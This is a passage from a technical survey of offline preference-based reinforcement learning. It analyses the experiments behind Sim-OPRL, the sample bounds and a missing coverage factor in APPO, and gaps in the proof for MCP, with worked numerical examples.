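Summing per-step widths can also make the penalty much too large. Suppose the labels show that a two-step trajectory has a return of 1, but one reward model assigns all of it to the first step and another assigns all of it to the second. Both models give the trajectory the same return, so its width is 0, but the two per-step widths add up to 2. The practical algorithm would therefore avoid this trajectory even though it can predict the return exactly.

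### Experimental results

Pace and colleagues counted how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimal return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over six runs. The online method, PbOP, is their adaptation of an algorithm from Chen and colleagues. It collects new trajectories in the real environment.

| Environment | Recorded pairs, random choice | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
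|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid, four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL's largest relative gain is in Star MDP, a problem with five states and three steps that illustrates the advantage of simulation. All the recorded trajectories pass through a state with a negative reward, so comparisons between them give little information about that state, but a simulated trajectory can avoid it. In Gridworld, MiniGrid and HalfCheetah (a simulated robot that has to run forward), Sim-OPRL needed 23 to 30% fewer labels than the better of the two methods that use recorded pairs.

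The sepsis simulation has 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of treatments, and the reward depends only on whether the patient survives. In this simulation, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many labels as the better method that used recorded pairs. Pace and colleagues also point out that doctors can judge synthetic trajectories without seeing real patients' records.

With a fixed budget of 30 labels, Sim-OPRL's advantage was less clear. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, it reached a return of 49, compared with 47 for the most uncertain recorded pairs, and the difference was well within the error margins. On a mixture of medium and expert data, the returns were 80 and 72, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

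Tests on Star MDP support the theory's emphasis on the transition model. Performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed pessimism about transitions from the simulations, and also when they removed pessimism from the final policy. Sim-OPRL needed more labels when the unlabelled dataset was smaller, and it needed the fewest when the recorded behaviour was close to optimal but still varied. Data from a fully optimal policy worked badly because every trajectory contained the same states and actions.

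All these experiments used labels generated by the environment's true reward function, so they do not test whether people can reliably compare simulated trajectories, particularly when an inaccurate model produces behaviour that could not occur in reality.

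## APPO: an adversarial penalty in place of the confidence set

The practical version of FREEHAND that Zhan and colleagues sketch, with a penalty in place of the constraint on the reward, takes the minimum over the whole reward class. A multiplier $\beta$ sets how much a bad fit to the labels costs:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big(V_r^\pi-V_r^\mu-\beta\,\ell(r)\big),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the labels. The policy and the reward can both be neural networks that take turns making gradient steps. The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward. The reward step uses one trajectory from the current policy, one from the reference distribution and one labelled pair. It lowers the reward of the first trajectory, raises that of the second and improves the fit to the label.

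Zhan and colleagues expect this relaxation to work because Rigter and colleagues had success with a similar one in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The preference-learning version needs known transitions to generate the policy's trajectories. Kang and Oh's algorithm, APPO (Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization), uses a different penalty and has a sample bound for unknown transitions.

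### A likelihood penalty needs the right multiplier

A short calculation shows how much depends on the multiplier. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on the average log-likelihood per label, so that $\lambda=\beta M$. Suppose a candidate reward has a root-mean-square error of $e$ in the return differences of the recorded pairs. Leaving out constants, it can lower the target policy's advantage by at most $C_r e$, and it pays a penalty of about $\lambda e^2/\kappa^2$. The largest net reduction is $C_r^2\kappa^2/(4\lambda)$. The true reward may also fit the labels slightly worse than $\hat r$, by about $\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/M$, which can make the returned policy look better than it is. The loss is then at most of the order of

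$$\frac{C_r^2\kappa^2}{4\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}.$$

With a fixed $\lambda$, the first term does not change with the number of labels. The best $\lambda$ is of order $C_r\kappa\sqrt{M/\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}$, which gives FREEHAND's rate. A penalty can therefore match FREEHAND's guarantee even where it does not reproduce the constrained minimum. But $\lambda$ has to grow with $\sqrt M$, and setting it requires knowing $C_r$ and $\kappa$.

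Kang and Oh start from a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first player chooses a policy to maximise its advantage over the reference policy. The second then chooses a reward to minimise that advantage plus a loss for deviating from $\hat r$. Kang and Oh reject the average log-likelihood as the loss because the game has no multiplier for it.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces trajectories A and B equally often, returns lie between 0 and 1, and B's return is 0.5 higher than A's. Suppose also that there are enough labels to make $\hat r$ exact. If the loss is the average log-likelihood with a multiplier of 1, the least favourable reward for the policy "always B" makes B's return 1 lower than A's. The policy that does best in this game chooses B only 53% of the time, so its expected return is about 0.23 lower than that of "always B".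 More labels would not help, since $\hat r$ is already exact.

### Penalising absolute differences

APPO's loss compares the return differences that $r$ and $\hat r$ assign to pairs of trajectories from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal E(r;\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)-\Delta_{\hat r}(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big|\Big].$$

Nobody has to label these pairs, so the algorithm can estimate the loss from the unlabelled dataset. The labels matter only through $\hat r$.

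A squared or likelihood-based loss is nearly flat around $\hat r$, so a small change in the reward barely raises it. The absolute value has a kink there, so every change raises the loss in proportion to its size. In the example, lowering B's return by $x$ reduces the advantage of "always B" by $x/2$ and raises the loss by $x/2$. If the loss has a weight $\lambda$ above 1, no such change helps the adversary, and the solution of the game is "always B".

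More generally, suppose a policy produces no trajectory more than $\lambda$ times as often as the reference policy. Changing the reward from $\hat r$ to $r$ then lowers the policy's advantage by at most the penalty, $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r;\hat r)$, so the policy's score in the game is its advantage under $\hat r$. If a policy produces some trajectory more than $2\lambda+1$ times as often as the reference policy, and the reward class is unrestricted, the adversary gains by lowering that trajectory's return as far as the class allows.

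So $\lambda$ is roughly a threshold for how rare a trajectory can be in the data before the algorithm treats it as unreliable. In the earlier example where B appeared once in 2,000 trajectories, $\lambda=2$ rules out a policy that always plays B, while with $\lambda=2{,}000$ the choice depends on the single informative label.

The threshold does not change with the number of labels. FREEHAND's confidence set shrinks as labels accumulate, so it gradually accepts policies that the data cover thinly. APPO does so only if someone raises $\lambda$. Its theorem requires a $\lambda$ above $C_{TR}$ and of the same order. In practice nobody knows $C_{TR}$, because it depends on the optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues can set FREEHAND's slack without knowing how well the data cover the target.

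### APPO-rollout: the version for known transitions

Kang and Oh first present a simpler algorithm, APPO-rollout, for cases where the transitions are known or the algorithm may act in the environment without collecting labels. It fits $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, starts from a policy $\pi^1$ that chooses actions uniformly at random, and repeats four steps for $t=1,\dots,T$:

1. Run the current policy $\pi^t$ to collect $K_1$ trajectories.
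2. Find the reward $r^t$ that minimises the policy's average return minus the average return in the unlabelled data, plus $\lambda$ times the loss.
3. Estimate $Q^t_h(s,a)$, the expected return from step $h$ onwards under $r^t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi^t$.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta Q^t_h(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

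The algorithm returns a mixture of the $T$ policies, which picks one at random at the start of each episode. The mixture's value is the average of the policies' values. Averaging their action probabilities in each state instead could give a different value.

For the third step, a subroutine follows the reference policy up to step $h$, takes an action from either the reference policy or $\pi^t$ with equal probability, and then follows $\pi^t$. It does this $K_2$ times for every step $h$ and fits a function to the resulting returns by least squares. The pseudocode passes $\hat r$ to this subroutine, but the explanation and the proof use $r^t$.

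APPO-rollout needs on the order of $C_{TR}^2\kappa^2H\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ labels. It also needs unlabelled pairs, for which Kang and Oh give $N=R^2\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, whereas FREEHAND needs no unlabelled data when the transitions are known. Kang and Oh describe this difference as a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation.

The number of new trajectories is much larger, because each of the $T$ rounds needs its own. Multiplying their values for $T$ and $K_2$ by the $H$ steps gives a total of order

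$$\frac{R^4H^5C_{ST}\ln|\mathcal A|\,\ln(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\mathcal F$ is the class of functions for the least-squares fit. With a simulator, these trajectories cost only computing time.

Kang and Oh compare this with DR-PO, an algorithm by Chang and colleagues that also assumes interaction without new labels. DR-PO's label bound grows linearly rather than quadratically with $C_{TR}$, but it also depends on a second coefficient, which measures how well the data cover every policy close to the reference policy. DR-PO needs this coefficient because it relies on staying close to the reference policy and is not explicitly pessimistic about the reward.

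### From rewards to value functions

Without known transitions, the algorithm cannot run $\pi^t$ to see what return it gets. APPO avoids this by searching over value functions instead of rewards. For any function $f_h(s,a)$, write $f_h(s,\pi)$ for its average over the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. If $Q_h$ is the value function of $\pi$ under the reward $r$, the performance difference lemma gives

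$$V_r^\pi-V_r^\mu=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\mu}\big[Q_h(s_h,\pi)-Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

At each recorded state, the right-hand side compares the actions of $\pi$ with the recorded action, assuming that $\pi$ chooses all later actions. All the states come from the reference policy, so stored data are enough to estimate the sum for a given $Q$.

A value function also determines the reward that produces it. Rearranging the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state, gives the induced reward

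$$r^f_h(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big].$$

If $f$ assigns a value of 0.9 to an action and the next state is worth 0.6 on average, the reward for the action must be 0.3. The algorithm can therefore choose $f$ freely and work out the reward from it, using a transition model $\hat P$ fitted by maximum likelihood. In each round, APPO solves

$$f^t\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F^H}\ \sum_{h=1}^H\hat{\mathbb E}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi^t)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\lambda\,\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\big|\Delta_{r^f}(\tau^0,\tau^1)-\Delta_{\hat r}(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big|\Big],$$

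where $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is an average over the unlabelled dataset and $\mathcal F$ is now the class of candidate value functions for one step. It then updates the policy as before:

$$\pi_h^{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_h^t(a\mid s)\exp\big(\eta f_h^t(s,a)\big).$$

APPO has no separate evaluation step, because $f^t$ is already the value function of $\pi^t$ under the reward that $f^t$ induces. That reward need not belong to the class $\mathcal R$.

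APPO uses the single transition estimate $\hat P$ throughout and gets all its pessimism from the value functions. Unlike FREEHAND-transition, it does not search for a least favourable transition model, so it avoids the joint minimum over rewards and transitions.

### The sample bound and its proof

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the reward is a sum over steps, that the classes $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal P$ contain the true functions for each step, and that $C_{TR}$ is finite. With $\lambda$ as above and $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal A|/(R^2T)}$, Kang and Oh state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most of the order of

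$$C_{TR}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2H\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}
+RH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\ln(H|\mathcal F|/\delta),\ \ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)\}}{N}}
+RH\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{T}}.$$

The first term depends on the labels, the second on the unlabelled data and the third on the number of rounds. The second term needs a correction, discussed below.

The proof splits the loss of each policy $\pi^t$ into three parts. Write $G_r(\pi)=V_r^\pi-V_r^\mu$ as before, and let $r^t$ be the reward that $f^t$ induces under the true transitions. Then

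$$V_{r^\star}^{\pi^\star}-V_{r^\star}^{\pi^t}
=\underbrace{G_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-G_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{reward estimate}}
+\underbrace{G_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)-G_{r^t}(\pi^\star)-G_{r^\star}(\pi^t)+G_{r^t}(\pi^t)}_{\text{adversarial step}}
+\underbrace{V_{r^t}^{\pi^\star}-V_{r^t}^{\pi^t}}_{\text{policy updates}}.$$

**Reward estimate.** Let $\varepsilon_r$ bound the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ in return differences on the data. This bound is of order $\kappa\sqrt{H\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/M}$, where the factor $H$ appears because the algorithm chooses one member of $\mathcal R$ for each step. Moving from the data to the target policy multiplies the mean squared error by at most $C_{TR}$, so the reward estimate contributes at most $\sqrt{C_{TR}}\,\varepsilon_r$.

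**Adversarial step.** By the coverage assumption, $G_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)-G_{r^t}(\pi^\star)$ is at most $C_{TR}$ times the loss of $r^t$, and therefore at most $\lambda$ times that loss. Since $f^t$ minimises the objective, its objective value is no higher than that of the value function of $\pi^t$ under the true reward, which induces $r^\star$. Comparing the two values cancels the remaining terms and leaves the error from finite data and the estimated transition model, plus $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^\star;\hat r)$, which is at most $\lambda\varepsilon_r$.

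**Policy updates.** The third part is the regret of the updates, which is how much worse they do on average than a fixed policy on the same sequence of value functions. The standard analysis of exponential weights bounds this regret at each state, for any sequence $f^1,\dots,f^T$ with values between 0 and $R$, so the bound holds at the states the target policy visits even if they are rare in the data. The regret, averaged over $T$ rounds and summed over $H$ steps, is of order $RH\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal A|/T}$.

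The factor $C_{TR}$ in the label term, which becomes $C_{TR}^2$ in the number of labels, comes from the adversarial step. Transferring a squared error to the target policy and taking the root gives a factor of only $\sqrt{C_{TR}}$, while transferring an absolute error gives the full $C_{TR}$. The absolute error has the kink that makes a fixed weight work, but it also makes APPO's label bound depend more strongly on coverage than FREEHAND's.

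### Where the fourth power comes from

To get the regret down to $\varepsilon$, APPO needs

$$T=\frac{R^2H^2\ln|\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, up to a constant. With $R=1$, $H=20$, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 55,000 rounds. The step size $\eta$ is then about 0.007, so if two actions differ in value by 1, one update changes the ratio of their probabilities by about 0.7%.

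The number of rounds affects how much data APPO needs because APPO uses the same unlabelled trajectories in every round. The objective for $f^t$ contains the policy $\pi^t$, which depends on those trajectories through the earlier value functions. The usual bound for a fixed policy therefore does not apply, and the proof has to show that the averages are accurate for every policy the updates could produce.

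At each step of the episode, a sequence of at most $T$ value functions determines the policy, so there are at most $|\mathcal F|^T$ possible policies per step. The loss for a whole trajectory involves a policy and a value function at all $H$ steps. The logarithm of the number of combinations is therefore about $HT\ln|\mathcal F|$. An induced reward can add up to about $RH$ over a trajectory, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give an error of order

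$$RH\sqrt{\frac{HT\ln(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and inserting $T$ gives

$$N=\frac{R^2H^3\,T\,\ln(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}
=\frac{R^4H^5\ln|\mathcal A|\,\ln(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

One factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the usual statistical rate, and the other comes from the number of rounds. The transition model does not add to this count, because the proof fits $\hat P$ on half of the unlabelled data and evaluates the objective on the other half.

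Reusing the data does not lower this bound, since a fresh batch in each round would give the same total. The policy would then be independent of the batch, so one round would need only $R^2H^3\ln(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, and $T$ rounds would need $T$ times as many.

FREEHAND's proof, by contrast, needs no union bound over policies.

Counting sequences of value functions can greatly overstate the number of different policies. With 10 states and four actions, a policy for one step has 30 free probabilities. Rounding each to the nearest thousandth leaves at most about $1000^{30}$ policies, whose natural logarithm is about 207. If $\mathcal F$ has $2^{100}$ members, the proof instead uses the logarithm of the number of sequences, which is about 3.8 million for 55,000 rounds. For problems with few states, one can count different policies instead of sequences, and the data requirement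 then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

The same holds for linear value functions. After $t$ rounds, the policy depends only on the sum of the earlier functions. That sum is linear in the same $d$ features, so $d$ numbers per step describe the policy for any $t$. Neural networks lack this property because a sum of networks is usually not a network of the same size. The fourth power therefore comes from the proof for general classes, and Kang and Oh do not prove that any algorithm, including APPO, needs that much data.

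### A missing coverage factor

The second term of the bound contains no measure of coverage, although the algorithm gives the loss a weight $\lambda$ of order $C_{TR}$. The objective in the appendix includes this weight, but in the last step of Lemma D.2, Kang and Oh sum the estimation errors without multiplying the error in the loss by $\lambda$. The corresponding lemma for APPO-rollout also omits this factor. They do not explain the omission, and their conference slides give the same bound.

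The unlabelled bound can't be right as printed. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that gives reward 1 with probability 0.5 and a risky one that gives reward 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. The risky action appears in a fraction $1/C$ of the episodes in the data. The printed number of unlabelled trajectories, $N$, does not depend on coverage, so $C$ can be $100N$. There is then a 99% chance that none of the unlabelled trajectories contains the risky action.

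Labels don't help, because APPO uses them only to fit the reward. The theorem allows the same $\lambda$ in both cases, since $C$ is an upper bound on the coverage ratio in each. APPO therefore cannot determine whether the risky action is good or bad, so in one of the two cases it must often lose at least 0.2, which contradicts the theorem for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Putting $\lambda$ back multiplies both parts of the unlabelled bound by $C_{TR}^2$:

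$$N=C_{TR}^2\,\max\left\{\frac{R^4H^5\ln|\mathcal A|\,\ln(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},\ \frac{R^2H^2\ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

A more careful proof might reduce this factor, but the example shows that some dependence on coverage must remain. FREEHAND-transition's bound has $C_P^2$ in the same place, which is at most $C_{TR}$. The gap in unlabelled data between the two methods is therefore larger than Kang and Oh state, and it grows as coverage worsens.

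### The value class

FREEHAND-transition needs a class of rewards and a class of transition models. APPO also needs the class $\mathcal F$. Kang and Oh assume that $\mathcal F$ contains the value function of every policy under every candidate reward, at every step, and that its members take values between 0 and $R$.

The proof needs a weaker condition than this. It compares $f^t$ only with the value function of $\pi^t$ under the true reward, so $\mathcal F$ has to contain just the true value functions of policies that the updates can produce. This condition is still strong because those policies are built from members of $\mathcal F$, so enlarging the class to include their value functions also creates new policies, whose value functions must be in the class too.

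A table with one entry for every step, state and action meets the condition automatically, because it can represent any value function. For a neural network, the condition is much harder to check than realizability of the reward. A network may represent the true reward well but not the long-run value of some intermediate policy. The comparison in the adversarial step then fails by the approximation error, which $\lambda$ can magnify.

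### What "computationally efficient" means for APPO

Each round of APPO consists of a minimisation over $\mathcal F$ and a policy update. If the set of actions is finite, the update is a formula that the algorithm can evaluate at any state it encounters. The minimisation has no confidence-set constraint, but it is generally still non-convex with neural networks.

This makes APPO oracle-efficient in the sense used earlier. It makes on the order of $R^2H^2\ln|\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ calls, and the theorem assumes that every call finds the exact minimum. If a call misses the minimum by some amount, that amount is added to the loss bound for that round. The final bound averages over rounds, so occasional errors raise it only slightly, but persistent errors do not average out.

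APPO runs in polynomial time in the tabular setting. Once the policy and $\hat P$ are fixed, the induced reward is linear in $f$, so the objective is a linear function plus an average of absolute values of linear functions, which a linear program can minimise. In the earlier example with 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, the program has 400 unknown values and one auxiliary variable for each unlabelled pair.

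FREEHAND-transition's planning step, by contrast, is NP-hard for some convex model classes even with few states. In the same problems, APPO only has to fit one maximum likelihood model, which is a convex problem, and then solve a sequence of linear programs. With the correction above, its sample bound is still polynomial in $C_{TR}$, the size of the table and $1/\varepsilon$, for a given $\kappa$. Finding a good policy from well-covered data is therefore feasible in cases where FREEHAND-transition's planning step is not.

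However, APPO's bound is weaker than FREEHAND's. It contains $C_{TR}^2$ instead of the smaller coefficients $C_r^2$ and $C_P^2$, and it depends on the size of the table instead of the size of a class of transition models, which may be much smaller. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match FREEHAND's bound in these problems remains open. APPO also does not handle rewards that depend arbitrarily on the whole trajectory, so the hardness of planning for such rewards does not affect it.

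### The neural version

The version that Kang and Oh tested differs from the one they analysed in several ways. It uses short trajectory segments and discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It trains two value networks, a separate network $V$ for state values, and a policy network together on small batches of data. It solves each minimisation only partially and keeps the latest policy instead of a mixture of all $T$ policies, which would require storing every value network.

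It also has no transition model. In the induced reward, the state that actually came next replaces the average over possible next states:

$$r^f(\tau)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(f(s_l,a_l)-\gamma V(s_{l+1})\big).$$

Subtracting $\hat r(\tau)$ from this sum gives the total temporal-difference error of the segment, which measures how far the values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The loss penalizes only the difference between the totals of the two segments in a pair.

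The replacement is exact in a deterministic environment, but it can make the loss useless when transitions are random. Suppose an episode has two steps and only one possible action, and the second state is drawn at random from two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Without discounting, the sum over the episode is $f(s_1)-V(s_2)+f(s_2)$. Because there is only one action, $V(s_2)$ equals $f(s_2)$, and the sum reduces to $f(s_1)$. This is the same for every episode, whatever values $f$ assigns to the two possible second states, so minimizing the loss cannot identify the right values. With the true transition model, by contrast, the loss is zero only if the two values differ by exactly 1.

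Kang and Oh also move $\lambda$ from the loss to the adversarial term. This only divides the objective by a constant, which does not change where its minimum is, but a larger $\lambda$ now makes the algorithm more pessimistic instead of less. Their default of 0.03 corresponds to a weight of about 33 on the loss, or more if one accounts for the neural version averaging over steps where the theory sums. They chose this value based on its results and did not estimate $C_{TR}$.

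On simulated robot tasks, this version performed about as well as established methods without such guarantees. The theorem does not explain that result, because it does not cover the missing transition model or the incomplete optimisation. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) has since proposed the algorithm PVO, which directly fits a value function that agrees with the preferences. Its motivation is that some existing algorithms require intractable optimisation and others suffer from unstable training and highly variable performance. The second criticism may well apply to APPO, because it trains two sets of networks against each other.

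## MCP: separate penalties on the reward and the transition model

APPO's bound on unlabelled data grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, and APPO needs a class of value functions that contains the values of its own intermediate policies. In *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2026) propose Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), which avoids both limitations. They describe it as the first offline method that is tractable and provably sample-efficient under partial coverage with unknown transitions. MCP searches for the least favourable reward and transition model, as FREEHAND-transition does, but it uses penalties instead of confidence sets, as APPO does.

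### The objective and the loop

MCP first fits a reward $\hat r$ and a transition model $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R,\ P\in\mathcal P}\ \Big(V^\pi_{r,P}-V^\mu_r+\lambda_1\,\mathcal E_1(r)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal E_2(P)\Big).$$

The penalty $\mathcal E_1$ is APPO's absolute loss, the average of $|\Delta_r-\Delta_{\hat r}|$ over the recorded pairs. The penalty $\mathcal E_2$ uses the absolute difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat P$ assign to each recorded next state. It sums these differences over all steps of both trajectories in a pair, then averages over pairs.

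The algorithm starts from a uniformly random policy $\pi^1$ and repeats three steps:

1. Find the reward $r^t$ and transition model $P^t$ that minimise the objective for the current policy $\pi^t$.
2. Inside the model $P^t$, compute $Q^t_h(s,a)$, the expected return under $r^t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi^t$.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta Q^t_h(s,a))$ and rescale.

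It returns a mixture of all $T$ policies, as APPO does.

Like APPO's weight $\lambda$, $\lambda_2$ sets a threshold for coverage. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. The risky action appears in 1% of the trajectories in the data, and there are enough trajectories to make $\hat P$ exact. If a policy takes the risky action with probability $p$, lowering that action's success probability by $x$ reduces the policy's value by $px$. With $\lambda_2=10$, the penalty for lowering it is $2\times0.01\times10\,x=0.2x$, where the factor 2 comes from the two trajectories in a pair.

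The worst-case model therefore keeps the estimated success probability if $p$ is at most 0.2 and reduces it to zero otherwise. The best policy under this objective takes the risky action 20% of the time and earns 0.58 instead of 0.9. This result would change with any $\lambda_2$ above 50, but not with more data.

### Why the fourth power disappears

APPO's fourth power arises because the current policy appears inside averages over the data, so the analysis needs a union bound that grows with the number of rounds. MCP's penalties don't involve the policy, since they only compare $r$ with $\hat r$ and $P$ with $\hat P$ on the recorded trajectories. The policy appears only in $V^\pi_{r,P}$, which MCP computes from a fully specified model, without sampling error.

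The concentration arguments in Wang and Zhou's appendix therefore take union bounds over rewards and transition models, but not over policies. For a class of $2^{100}$ transition models, the relevant logarithm is about 139, counting all pairs of a candidate and a possible $\hat P$. It doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so running MCP for more rounds takes more computation but no more data. The corresponding number for APPO was about 3.8 million after 55,000 rounds.

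MCP shares this advantage with FREEHAND because both have a model to plan in. MCP also needs realizability only for the rewards and transitions, because the model determines the value of every policy.

### A coefficient for the algorithm's own policies

Wang and Zhou use a single dataset of $n$ labelled pairs. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the loss relative to a target policy by the order of

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{T}}+\kappa R\,\tilde C_R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}+RH\,(\tilde C_P+M_P)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

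with bracketing numbers in place of $|\mathcal R|$ and $|\mathcal P|$ for infinite classes. The coefficients $\tilde C_R$ and $\tilde C_P$ divide a candidate's average error along the target policy by its average error on the data. The third coefficient applies the same idea to the policies that MCP passes through:

$$M_P=\max_{t,h}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^t}}\big[\|P^t_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^\star_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big]}{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\|P^t_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^\star_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big]}.$$

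$M_P$ can be large even when the data cover the target policy well. In the example, the initial policy takes the risky action half the time, 50 times as often as it appears in the data, so $M_P$ is at least 50. If only one recorded trajectory in 10,000 contained the risky action, $M_P$ would be at least 5,000. If none did, $M_P$ would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing, even for a target policy that always takes the safe action and that the data cover perfectly.

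Nobody can calculate $M_P$ in advance, because it depends on the true transitions and on policies the algorithm has not yet produced. The theorem nevertheless sets $\lambda_2$ to the order of $R\sqrt{\tilde C_PM_P}$, which is circular because $\lambda_2$ influences which policies the algorithm produces. Wang and Zhou also prove that MCP does about as well as the policy that collected the data, but this guarantee contains $M_P$ too.

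If the theorem holds and $M_P$ stays moderate, the data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Wang and Zhou contrast this with APPO's $1/\varepsilon^4$, but they state MCP's count for a loss of $R\varepsilon$ and APPO's for a loss of $\varepsilon$. For a loss of $\varepsilon$, MCP's count is $R^2$ times the printed one, or 100 times for $R=10$.

### Gaps in the proof

The proof of Theorem 4.1 has several gaps, most of which concern the claim that the worst-case models $r^t$ and $P^t$ stay close to the true reward and transition model on the data.

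For the transition model, Lemma B.4 bounds the penalty $\mathcal E_2(P^t)$ by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This bound requires a limit on how far a policy's value under $P^t$ can fall below its true value, but the inequality that Wang and Zhou use limits only how far it can rise above. The lemma also applies $M_P$ to the errors of $\hat P$, although $M_P$ is defined only for the errors of $P^t$.

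The example shows that the lemma is false. For the initial policy, the worst-case model reduces the risky action's success probability from 0.9 to 0, and $\mathcal E_2(P^1)$ is 0.018 regardless of the amount of data. Setting $\lambda_2=10$ is consistent with the theorem for a target policy that always takes the safe action, since $\tilde C_P$ is then about 1 and $M_P$ is 50.

For the reward, Lemma B.8 relies on an error bound that Zhan and colleagues proved for rewards in their confidence set, but Wang and Zhou state it for every reward in the class. If the bound held for the whole class, every candidate reward would be nearly correct on the data and labels would be unnecessary.

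The penalty $\mathcal E_2$ is also too weak for the proof, which uses it as a distance between whole distributions. Suppose 1,000 next states are equally likely, and a candidate model moves 10% of the probability to a state that never occurs. This can change a policy's value by $0.1R$. But each observed next state loses only 0.0001 in probability, so the penalty at that step is a thousandth of the probability moved. Comparing the full distributions $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ at the recorded states and actions fixes this without new data.

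The last gap concerns the policy updates. Exponential weights have low regret at each state. Wang and Zhou sum this regret over the states that the target policy would visit in the model $P^t$. But $P^t$ changes from round to round, so losses at a state in some rounds may no longer cancel against gains in others.

### A repair that removes $M_P$

The argument that Kang and Oh used for APPO's adversarial step repairs the proof if rewards are sums over steps and $\mathcal E_2$ compares full distributions. The models $r^t$ and $P^t$ minimise the objective, so they score no higher than the true models:

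$$V^{\pi^t}_{r^\star,P^\star}-V^\mu_{r^\star}\ \ge\ V^{\pi^t}_{r^t,P^t}-V^\mu_{r^t}+\lambda_1\big[\mathcal E_1(r^t)-\mathcal E_1(r^\star)\big]+\lambda_2\big[\mathcal E_2(P^t)-\mathcal E_2(P^\star)\big].$$

Wang and Zhou drop $\mathcal E_1(r^t)$ and $\mathcal E_2(P^t)$ from the right-hand side, because leaving out positive terms keeps the inequality valid. They then have to bound the errors of $r^t$ and $P^t$ by other means, which introduces $M_P$ into the theorem.

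Keeping both terms is better. Apart from estimation error, the errors of $r^t$ and $P^t$ along the target policy total at most $\tilde C_R\,\mathcal E_1(r^t)+R\,\tilde C_P\,\mathcal E_2(P^t)$. If $\lambda_1\ge\tilde C_R$ and $\lambda_2\ge R\,\tilde C_P$, the penalties cancel this total, however far the worst-case models are from the truth.

The regret is also easy to handle because it can be summed over the states that the target policy visits in the true environment, which are the same in every round. Computing $Q^t$ from $P^t$ instead of $P^\star$ introduces an error, but this is the transition error that the penalty already cancels.

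Only the estimation errors and the regret remain. With $M$ labelled pairs for fitting $\hat r$ and $N$ unlabelled pairs for everything else, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\tilde C_R\left(\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}\right)+RH\,\tilde C_P\sqrt{\frac{\ln(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{N}}+RH\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{T}}.$$

This bound contains no $M_P$, and the required amounts of both kinds of data grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The last term has a factor $H$ because regret accumulates over all $H$ steps. Wang and Zhou leave out this factor, which affects the number of rounds but not the amount of data.

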